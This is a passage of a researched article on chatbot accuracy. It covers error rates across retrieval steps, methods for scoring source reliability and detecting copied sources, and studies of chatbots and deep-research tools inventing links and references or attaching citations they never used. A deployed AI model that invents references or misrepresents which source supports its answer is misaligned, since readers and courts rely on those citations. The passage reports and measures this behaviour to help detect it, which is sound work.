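Small failure rates at each step add up. Suppose that a good page exists for 95% of questions, that the search finds it 90% of the time, that the model then relies on it 90% of the time, and that the answer reports it correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all four steps succeed is

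$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.73$$

About 27% of answers would lack proper support, although no single step fails more than 10% of the time. Some of these answers would still be right, because the model may have learned them in training.

The odds are better when the danger is one particular false page, because its claim has to get through the search, the model's judgement and the wording of the answer to reach the user, and any of these can stop it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* compares such defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes line up. The false claim about bees got through every defence. The Kalamazoo Beacon got through ChatGPT's search but not Google's, which showed none of the network's sites on its first page of results.

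How to fix an error depends on which step failed. When Gemini miscounted the small boats, it had the right figures but combined them wrongly, so better sources would not have helped. When DeepSeek named the wrong prime minister in September, plenty of correct pages were available, but it either did not search for them or did not use them.

### Uses that can tolerate these errors

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily the user could discover it. A user should check an answer before acting on it if

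$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking. For questions about how to vote, IFPG's rate of misleading errors makes $p$ about 0.059. If a voter can look up the deadline on an official website in two minutes, the check is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost the equivalent of more than 34 minutes. Most people who bother to ask about a deadline would presumably value their vote more highly than that.

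Chatbots are now accurate enough to settle an argument about football, introduce an unfamiliar subject, or find documents that the user will then read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his own field. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

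The same rates are too high for a drug dose, a registration deadline or the rules for a benefit, unless the user checks the answer against an official source. They are also too high where nobody is likely to check. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions two examples. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a legal case, and OpenAI's transcription system Whisper invented misleading passages in records of medical conversations. A customer reasonably assumes that an airline's chatbot describes the airline's policy correctly, and a doctor who reads a transcript may no longer remember what the patient said.

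Readers cannot tell from a chatbot's tone which answers need checking. Chris Morris, the head of Full Fact, said the chatbots in its benchmark sounded equally confident whether their answers were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet.

A chatbot's errors can also affect many people at once. Someone who misremembers a voter registration deadline may mislead a few friends, and other people will make different mistakes. A chatbot that relies on an out-of-date page can give the same wrong deadline to everyone in a district who asks.

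## Knowledge-Based Trust and weighting sources by their record

A chatbot might avoid some of these errors if its search software gave more weight to websites with a good record. Nobody can check millions of websites by hand, so *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from a team at Google, proposed a way to estimate their accuracy automatically. It defined a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct, so stating few facts doesn't lower a site's score. Later systems apply the same idea to the documents that a chatbot retrieves.

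### Estimating sites and facts together

Software first reduces each page to short statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". If the team knew which statements were true, it could count each site's mistakes. If it knew which sites were accurate, it could work out which statements were probably true. It knew neither, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

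1. Give every site the same accuracy, 80%.
2. For each fact, treat the sites' statements as weighted votes and calculate the probability of each value.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If a site has accuracy $A$ and a fact has $n$ possible wrong values, the site's vote is worth

$$\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

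The probability of a value is proportional to $e$ raised to the sum of its votes. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If every page has an accuracy of 60% and there are ten possible wrong values, each vote is worth 2.7. The votes for American total 10.8 and those for Kenyan total 5.4, which gives probabilities of 99.5% and 0.4%. The next round lowers the accuracy of the two pages that stated Kenyan, so their votes count for less on every other fact. A site with 90% accuracy has a vote worth 4.5, and one with 30% accuracy has a vote worth 1.5.

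By 2009, Dong had helped develop this loop to combine conflicting databases. The 2015 version also separates websites' mistakes from the far more common mistakes of the software that reads them. In the Obama example, five programs read eight pages, and their misreadings leave the USA and Kenya tied at 12 votes each. The method compares the programs with one another to work out what each page really states. Dong and colleagues applied it to 2.8 billion statements and had enough data to score 5.6 million websites.

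### Accuracy and popularity

Google's PageRank scores a page by the links to it. Dong and colleagues argue that such signals mostly measure popularity. In a random sample of 2,000 websites, they found almost no relation between PageRank and their own accuracy score. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 had a PageRank in the top 15% of websites, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The researchers also examined 100 websites with accuracy scores above 90%. They judged 85 trustworthy, so a high score was usually deserved. To qualify, a site needed at least nine of ten sampled statements to be correct and had to meet similar conditions on relevance, triviality and extraction errors. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ranking by links would have missed most of them. Because the sample included only high-scoring sites, it can't show how many accurate sites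 received low scores.

### Weighting the documents a chatbot retrieves

Ordinary retrieval chooses documents by how well they match the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds a weight for each source, estimated in advance from a set of test questions. For each question, a language model answers from one source's documents at a time, or replies "I don't know". Another program discards answers that the documents don't support, and the method takes a vote among the rest.

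A source's estimated accuracy is the share of its answers that match those that won the vote. Its new weight is the number of sources multiplied by this accuracy, minus 1. The vote repeats with the new weights until they settle, so nobody has to supply the right answers. When a user later asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops when four have provided an answer.

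One question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. A simple majority vote would choose 2018. But the estimated accuracies were 26% and 32% for the two sources that gave 2018 and 89% for the one that gave 2017. Weighting the answers by these accuracies gives 2018 a total of 1.48 and 2017, the correct answer, a total of 4.34.

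The table shows accuracy on questions from the Natural Questions collection, using Llama3-8B and nine simulated sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True accuracies as weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
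| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The weights made no difference when nearly all the sources were good, but a large difference when most were bad. The method could identify two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source chose at random among nine wrong answers. On average, the right answer would get about 1.5 votes per question, and each wrong answer only about 0.4. If the bad sources had all chosen the same wrong answer, it would have received about 3.8 votes, and the method would probably have rated the bad sources as the reliable ones.

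Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims, using Google News to check them. The method estimated that one politician's claims were right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking website PolitiFact. For another politician, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. Fact-checkers had already examined these claims, so the search may have found published verdicts on them.

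Newer systems set their weights differently. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) scores how well each document matches the question, then multiplies that score by a fixed weight for the type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 48% to 72%, provided that the software could identify weak sources from their labels. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates each source's score from users' feedback on the answers it contributed to.

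Feedback can also affect the scores of documents that nobody has judged. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) link documents that support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source. Their software gives each document a trust score between 0 and 1. It chooses scores that are similar for documents that agree, add up to about 1 for documents that contradict each other, and stay close to people's judgements where these exist. It then ranks documents by a weighted average of trust (60%) and relevance (40%), and shows the trust scores to the model.

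In the test collections, half of the questions came with invented documents supporting a wrong answer. With simulated feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. The share of right answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

In two of the three collections, however, each simulated source contained only factual documents or only false ones, so feedback on one document was strong evidence about the others. In one comparison, ordinary retrieval led to right answers 31% of the time, feedback alone 36%, and the full method 49%. The share was still 44% when Li and Chen removed the links between documents from the same source, so most of the gain did not depend on that simplification.

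### Independent sources and copies

A method that adds up votes has to account for sources that copy one another. In an invented example, a source that is right 90% of the time affirms a yes-or-no claim, and six websites that are each right 60% of the time deny it. Before reading any of them, a reader gives the claim a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the good source, and by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, for each independent denial. With $k$ independent denials, the odds that the claim is true are

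$$9 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{k}$$

If all six websites are independent, the odds that the claim is true are 0.79, a probability of 44%, so the six weak sources outweigh the good one. If the six are copies of one page, they count as a single denial, and the odds are 6, a probability of 86%. Five independent denials would give a probability of 54%, so if just one of the six sites had copied another, the claim would be more likely true than false.

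A reader can account for possible copying without proof of it. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance that all six websites copied one page, and otherwise assume the sites are independent. Six independent websites of this quality would all agree about 5% of the time, while copies always agree. Because the six do agree, copying is now much more likely than 10%, and the probability that the claim is true is 79%.

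Software can look for copying by comparing the sources' other statements. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) treats many shared false values as strong evidence of copying. Suppose two websites are each right about 60% of facts, and each fact has ten possible wrong values. The websites would give the same wrong value for 1.6% of facts if they were independent, and for 40% if one copied everything from the other, which is 25 times as often. They would give the same right value for 36% of facts if independent and 60% if one copied the other. That ratio is only 1.7 because accurate websites often agree without copying.

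For the same reason, this test fails when websites copy from a good source, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015). The survey adds that several websites may copy the same original or copy from one another in a chain. *Scaling up Copy Detection* reports that one server can check thousands of sources in seconds, but Dong and colleagues did not consider copy-detection techniques ready for billions of web sources. Knowledge-Based Trust therefore treats websites as independent, although some copy from others.

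Sources can also be partly dependent. Several newspapers may use the same press release, for instance, and each check a different detail. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance. If the correlation between errors is $\rho$, then $k$ sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Six sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. Counting them as six exaggerates the evidence, but counting them as one discards some of it.

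A chatbot's developers can't leave this adjustment to the model, since Schuster and colleagues found that exact repetition sways models even when it adds no evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes an explicit test. A judging model traces each cited source's support for a claim to its origin, and groups reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release. The citations pass only if they have at least two separate origins, such as different interviews, experiments or datasets. The test depends on whether the documents show where their information came from, so a website that copies without acknowledgement could still look independent.

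### Errors that many sources share

Methods that estimate a source's accuracy from its agreement with other sources can settle on a false answer. If most websites repeat a myth, the method counts the myth as true, lowers its accuracy estimates for the websites that reject it, and gives those websites less influence in the next round. Detecting copies doesn't solve this problem when many people have made the same mistake independently.

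The part of Li and Chen's method that compares documents shows why agreement alone is not enough. For each pair of documents $i$ and $j$, with trust scores $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the software tries to make one of these quantities small:

$$(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2 \quad \text{if they agree}, \qquad (\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2 \quad \text{if they contradict each other}$$

Suppose two documents agree and a third contradicts both. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 make every term zero, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. In general, replacing every score $\tau$ with $1-\tau$ leaves all the terms unchanged. The links between documents show which documents are on each side of a dispute, but not which side is right, so Li and Chen rely on feedback from people to settle that.

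Dong and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They set some starting values by checking statements against Freebase, a large public database of facts, instead of starting every site at 80%. This reduced the average squared error of the main method's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. The improvement may be overstated, because the team also used Freebase to score the results. They counted a statement as false if Freebase gave a different value for the same fact, so a website's correct statement would have counted as false where Freebase was wrong.

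Feedback can introduce errors. Li and Chen suggest that clicks and reading time could signal reliability, but a gossip site may score highly on both. Their method still beat the version without feedback when 40% of the judgements were wrong. However, those errors were random, and users who share a mistaken belief would tend to make the same ones.

### Uneven and missing records

A website can be reliable on one subject and poor on another. A football site might report scores accurately but get most of its transfer news from rumours. Dong and colleagues' method can estimate accuracy separately for each page and each kind of fact, such as dates or places of birth. But 74% of the pages in their data provided fewer than five statements. If a source is right 80% of the time, an estimate based on five statements has a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a hundred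 statements. The method therefore merges small records, first across a website's pages for one kind of fact and then across the whole website. This makes the estimate more stable but can hide differences between subjects.

The most reliable source may also not cover the question. When Hwang and colleagues gave their system 1,000 sources, it got 68.9% of answers right using the four most reliable ones, and 76.8% using the four most reliable ones that had an answer. A little-known source can therefore help when better-known ones don't cover the question.

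New and local publications have little or no record. A common statistical remedy is to start each one at an average value and let its own record gradually replace it. For example, a system could credit every new website with ten imaginary facts, seven of them right. If the site's first four real facts were correct, its estimated accuracy would be 11/14, or 79%. If 90 of its first 100 were correct, the estimate would be 97/110, or 88%. This method would give both honest new local papers and new propaganda sites some influence from the start.

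Reports in such publications are also harder to check, because few other sources cover the same events. In Hwang and colleagues' test on real claims, the method judged 93% to 95% of the two politicians' claims correctly, but only 79.5% of posts from an account that shared breaking news. The team attributes the difference to the lack of other sources on recent events and expects similar difficulty with specialised subjects.

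Reliable sources are sometimes wrong and unreliable ones are sometimes right, so a source's weight should affect the estimated probability of a claim without overriding direct evidence about it. Records also go out of date, and a hacked account could spread falsehoods under a good score until the next update. Counting false facts doesn't detect one-sided selection of true ones, so the fake local news sites that promoted Democratic candidates might have scored well.

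### Disputes over who rates the sources

Developers can also use human ratings from raters such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which assess news outlets on criteria including factual accuracy, transparency and editorial independence. These ratings are open to dispute, especially on politics. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), which uses Media Bias/Fact Check as its standard, acknowledges that political labels are partly subjective. The best-known raters are also American and mostly cover Western outlets, so software that treats a missing rating as a bad one will penalise a careful newspaper in Nairobi that they haven't rated.

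Estimating accuracy from facts avoids some of these disputes, because a newspaper's politics don't affect whether it gives the right date for a vote. But somebody still has to choose which facts to check and what to check them against. Raters could make their decisions easier to challenge by publishing the errors they found and keeping the accuracy score separate from any political label.

Language models could rate outlets that no person has examined. Yang and Menczer tested this in 2025 by asking models to rate news sources from their names alone. According to Liao and Cao, the ratings agreed only moderately with those of human experts, and whether the models gave a rating depended on how popular the source was. Models are therefore least helpful for obscure outlets, which most need a rating.

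In Liao and Cao's own tests of seven models with screenshots, the larger models' rankings of eight well-known outlets were closer to Media Bias/Fact Check's. The result may not extend to small or foreign outlets. Agreement also doesn't show that a model can assess an outlet for itself, since its training data may have included the raters' published scores. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) therefore examines how models arrive at their ratings of 2,302 outlets, and also compares those ratings with NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's.

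### Imitating a trusted source

Once publishers know that software favours certain sources, they have a reason to imitate those sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the claimed origin of evidence changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the prompt confirmed that origin. Tying the scores to the address the software fetched a page from defeats a forged heading, but an article that a trusted website republished from elsewhere would still benefit from that website's score.

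A publisher could also build a good record by stating obvious truths. A website with 990 of them and ten harmful falsehoods is 99% accurate. Dong and colleagues found an innocent version of this problem on a website about Hindi films, where most of the sampled statements said that a film's language was Hindi. Of the 100 high-scoring websites they examined, 12 had too few nontrivial statements. They suggest giving less weight to facts that rarely vary, so that a publisher would have to be right about harder questions to earn a high score.

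A publisher could report accurately for years and then use its reputation to spread one important falsehood. Requiring two independent origins for serious claims would offer some protection, but it would also hold back a true story that only one newspaper had uncovered.

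## Fabricated references and citation checking

A chatbot that picks good sources can still cite them badly, for example by linking to a page that doesn't exist or to one about something else. Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a 2019 paper. A careful reader would check three things:

1. **Existence.** Did anyone publish this paper?
2. **Support.** Does the paper state or imply that the drug is safe in pregnancy?
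3. **Truth.** Is the drug in fact safe in pregnancy?

Citation checking tests whether a cited source exists and supports the claim. It can't establish that the claim is true, because the source could be wrong. Finding that out takes other evidence, such as later trials or an estimate of the source's reliability. Lawyers also need to know whether a real, accurately described law or judgment applies to the matter at hand. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese-language legal research reports written by AI, scores this as well.

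### References that do not exist

Web search doesn't stop chatbots from inventing references. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the article in the first three results. The AI tools often gave a wrong or speculative answer when they should have declined to answer, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of the article on other websites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

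Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. When a link failed to open, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A saved copy meant that the page had existed and since gone offline, and they counted links without one as invented. Across ten products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. A few of the apparently invented links may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

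The deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%. Its reports averaged 113 links per question, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's deep research mode invented 3.5% of its links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have restricted the links to pages the software had actually visited, but they couldn't confirm this from outside. In four other OpenAI models, none of the failed links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models had composed the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

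Newer products still invent links. *Artificial Ignorance*, published by Issues & Insights in August 2026, describes a test of the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude by Just Facts, an American research organisation whose president, James Agresti, wrote the article. Just Facts asked each chatbot 100 multiple-choice questions, some designed to elicit falsehoods associated with the political left and others with the right, and asked for sources. The chatbots gave 419 links, of which 104 led to pages that didn't exist. Just Facts found no trace of 86 of these in the Wayback Machine or on Google.

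That is about 21% of the links, a higher rate than Rao and colleagues found for any product. Just Facts put all the questions in one spreadsheet, which may have contributed, because a chatbot given a hundred questions at once may not search for each one.

A journalism professor in Quebec had similar trouble with ordinary news. J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month* describes how he asked seven chatbots every morning in September 2025 for the five most important events in the province, with a link to an article on each. Only 37% of the 839 responses included a complete and genuine link. Many of the others linked to an error page or a news outlet's home page. Gemini attributed a story about a school bus strike to an outlet called "fake-example.ca", when the buses were actually off the road that day because of a technical fault.

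An invented scientific reference can still have a working link. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reports an experiment at Deakin University in which ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on mental health, with 176 references in total. It invented 35 of them, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors such as a wrong date or page number. Almost all the invented references had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper. In 64% of these cases the DOI was genuine but belonged to an unrelated paper, so software that only tested whether the link worked would have passed the reference.

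### Courts, consultancies and journals

In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Rao and colleagues also mention a paper with authors from Tsinghua University that was withdrawn from a machine learning conference after reviewers noticed AI-generated references.

Large firms have made the same mistake. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a publication on AI by the consultancy KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, warned at the time that invented citations were becoming more common.

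The best count of fabricated references comes from medicine. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references in nearly 2.5 million papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests that these tools caused the increase but doesn't prove it, since the audit did not establish who or what wrote each reference.

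The total is still small, as the team found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. This is probably an undercount, because the audit covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. That excluded 23% of the references, HealthDay reports. The papers with invented references had all passed peer review. By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them, according to Issues & Insights.

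### Real pages that do not support the claim

Just Facts' results can be arranged by check, because it put each faulty link in a single category.

| Check | Links that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | 315 of 419 | 75% |
| It supports the chatbot's answer | 205 of 315 | 65% |
| It is correct, in Just Facts' judgement | 192 of 205 | 94% |

Of the 110 pages that existed but did not support the chatbot's answer, 77 did not answer the question, 18 were on an unrelated subject, and 15 contradicted the chatbot's answer. Across all the chatbots, 46% of the links passed all three checks, ranging from 32% for Grok to 57% for ChatGPT. The chatbots got about 82% of the questions right, so many right answers came with a link that failed at least one check.

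Just Facts wrote the questions, decided the right answers and judged the links itself. Many of the questions were already online. Others can easily verify its count of missing pages, but its judgements about which pages were wrong are more open to dispute, especially on political subjects.

In the Quebec experiment, 47% of the summaries were accurate and just over 45% were only partly accurate. Some reversed the meaning of the article. Grok wrote that asylum seekers had been mistreated in the town of Chibougamau, but the newspaper report it cited described their trip there as a success, with job offers for 19 of the 22.

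In 111 stories, the chatbots reported an event correctly but added a conclusion of their own. ChatGPT wrote that an accident north of Quebec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but the article mentioned no such debate. A reader who opens the link and finds the accident described correctly may assume that the debate is real too. A careful checker therefore has to look for the event and the conclusion separately in the source.

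### How automatic checking works

Checking every claim by hand takes too long for a report with a hundred links, so developers use software. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million", and cites a page on local history. A typical checker works in four steps:

1. **Resolve the reference.** The software requests the page. For a paper or a court case, it looks up the identifier in a database and compares the title, authors and date with those the chatbot gave.
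2. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model separates the date of opening from the cost.
3. **Find the passage.** The software divides the page into short passages and picks those closest in meaning to each claim.
4. **Judge support.** A second model reads the claim and the passage and chooses a verdict, such as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

Ordinary software can handle most of the first step. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that sorts links into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper reports elsewhere that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, so the improvement may have been smaller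 than the main figures suggest.

In 10% to 20% of cases the program couldn't tell whether a page existed, usually because the website had a paywall or blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 89% led to live pages. A checker that rejected every unknown link would therefore discard many good references, including a lot of academic papers.

The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

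Errors in the later steps are harder to notice. If the splitting model leaves out a claim, nobody checks it. If the software picks the wrong passage, the judging model will reject a claim that the page supports two paragraphs further down. The judging model can also miss a small but important difference, such as that between a drug that "may reduce" pain in mice and one that reduces it in people.

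### How often checkers agree with people

To measure a checker's accuracy, researchers ask people to judge some of the same claims. The simplest score is the share on which the checker and a person give the same verdict. This can be misleading when most claims are supported. If both call 90% of claims supported, they would agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

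$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the checker and the person in this example agreed on 90% of claims, kappa would be only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

Recent studies have tested checkers on different kinds of material. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judged whether word-for-word quotations supported clinical claims. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) covers individual fields of bibliographic entries, such as author and year. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) covers claims in long research reports, and *GANDR* (2026) those in legal answers.

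| Study | What the checker judged | Same verdict as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Quotations for clinical claims | 89–91% | 0.81–0.86 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | Chinese legal citations | – | 0.82 |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* | Fields in bibliographic entries | 80% | 0.67 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Citations in research reports | 75% | – |
| *GANDR* | Claims in legal answers, four verdicts | 46% | 0.28 |

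Checkers did best when the evidence was a short quotation. The two people who judged the clinical claims agreed with each other 91% of the time, barely more often than the model agreed with them. Both accepted all 30 quotations that the model had called fully supportive. This kind of work may not require a large model. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini sorted citation failures into categories with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority view of three people.

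The figure for *GANDR* is low partly because the tool and two annotators with legal training often chose different verdicts for a claim even when they agreed that it lacked full support. A quarter of the sample consisted of claims that the tool had labelled "miscited", its least reliable verdict. The annotators agreed with each other on 35 of these claims and confirmed the tool's label for 15 of them. The tool may therefore be useful for flagging claims that a lawyer should check, but not for identifying what is wrong with them.

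In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the checking model and the researchers disagreed in 31% of cases about whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of these disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers had rejected, so it passed about a quarter of all the claims against their judgement. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and agreement rose from 69% to 75% without it.

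Other checkers are too strict. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims as unsupported that a human annotator accepted, out of 102. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. A chatbot's score for citation support therefore depends partly on which model judges it, and a company could improve its published score by choosing a lenient judge.

### Errors that the checker shares

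A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. Suppose the writing model misreports its source in 10% of claims, and an independent checker catches 80% of those errors. Then 2% of the claims will still be wrong. But if the checker misreads the source in the same way as the writing model for half of those errors, it will miss that half. If it catches 80% of the other half, 6% of the claims will still be wrong.

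Two models from the same company, or trained on much the same text, might well share errors of this kind. Tests against human judges won't necessarily reveal this, because a checker could agree with people on 90% of an ordinary sample and still fail on exactly the claims the writing model tends to get wrong. To find out, researchers would have to report separately how many of the writing model's errors the checker catches.

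Developers can reduce the risk by using another company's model as the judge and leaving as much as possible to ordinary software. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations*, simple text matching settled 94% of the fields without a model's judgement.

### Citations attached after the answer

A citation can pass checks that the page exists and supports the claim even though the model never used the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. When asked for the capital, the model answers from memory and then cites whichever retrieved document agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not depend on the document.

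In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan tested how easily a model can be led to cite a passage because of its wording. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B five passages and a question, and it answered with a citation after each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

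One question was who plays the Joker in the film The Dark Knight. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Another passage summarised an episode of a Batman television series and didn't mention Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

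The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it almost never moved. Web pages rarely end with pasted fragments of a chatbot's answer, so these figures show how often a few matching words can move a citation, not how many ordinary citations are wrong.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly better, and one was slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a big improvement is unlikely. Rewards for correct answers don't depend on whether the model cites the page it used.

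A chatbot that answers without searching has no retrieved page to cite, and tracing its answer back to the training text is difficult. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine small models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and then tried to identify the article behind each answer. The best existing search method ranked a true source in its top ten 37% of the time, and their own method did so 52% of the time. To make the task realistic, they included altered copies of the articles that kept the subject and style but left out the crucial fact. A reference found this way would still need to be checked against the answer, because a page can closely resemble an answer without containing it.

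An answer is more likely to track the truth if the model used the page it cites. A registration deadline taken from an official website will change when the website does, but one the model recalled from memory before adding a matching link may not.

### What perfect checking would achieve

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, each with one reference. 98% of the references exist, 90% of those support the claim, and 85% of the supporting pages are right. Call a claim sound if its reference passes all three checks. The share of sound claims is

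$$0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.75$$

A perfect check of whether each cited source exists and supports its claim would remove 118 claims and leave 882. But it wouldn't identify sources that are themselves wrong, so 132 of the remaining claims would still rely on a false source. The share of sound claims would rise only from 75% to 85%.

An imperfect checker can achieve most of this gain. If it caught 80% of the bad references and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, about 83% of the remaining claims would be sound, but it would also remove 75 sound claims. Better sources would help about as much as better checking. If 95% of the supporting pages were right, 84% of the claims would be sound without checking, and 95% with perfect checking.

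The most that citation checking can achieve depends on the subject. Just Facts judged that 94% of the supporting pages in its study were correct, so perfect checking would have raised the share of sound references from 46% to 94%. Its questions had definite answers, many of them in official statistics. Checking could achieve much less for a rumour that only propaganda websites had covered. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that in Forum AI's study, chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. A checker would pass any such citation if the article contained the claim.

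### Selective citation

An answer can also mislead even when every reference passes all three checks. Suppose that, out of ten good trials of a food supplement, two found a benefit and eight found none. A chatbot that reports only the two positive trials gives a false impression, even if everything it says about them is true. To notice this, a checker would have to search for evidence that the answer left out, which takes much more work than reading the cited pages.

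The choice of sources can also affect the balance of an answer on a political subject. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of chatbots that judged political claims with the help of web search. Nearly 99% of the sources they cited had a NewsGuard rating of generally credible, but the mix leaned left. This doesn't show that any verdict was wrong, and the lean may partly reflect which outlets publish fact checks. The same study found that accuracy improved when researchers supplied well-chosen evidence, with a standard score rising from 0.27 to 0.90 out of 1.

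### Readers who do not click

Citations help only if somebody follows them. In a Northwestern University study described by Columbia Journalism Review, participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN and the New York Times, often without opening the links. Some reasoned that because they trusted CNN, they could trust a chatbot that cited it. But the linked CNN article could be about something else, or might not exist.

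Readers who judge an answer by its references may favor wrong answers. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. The company graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

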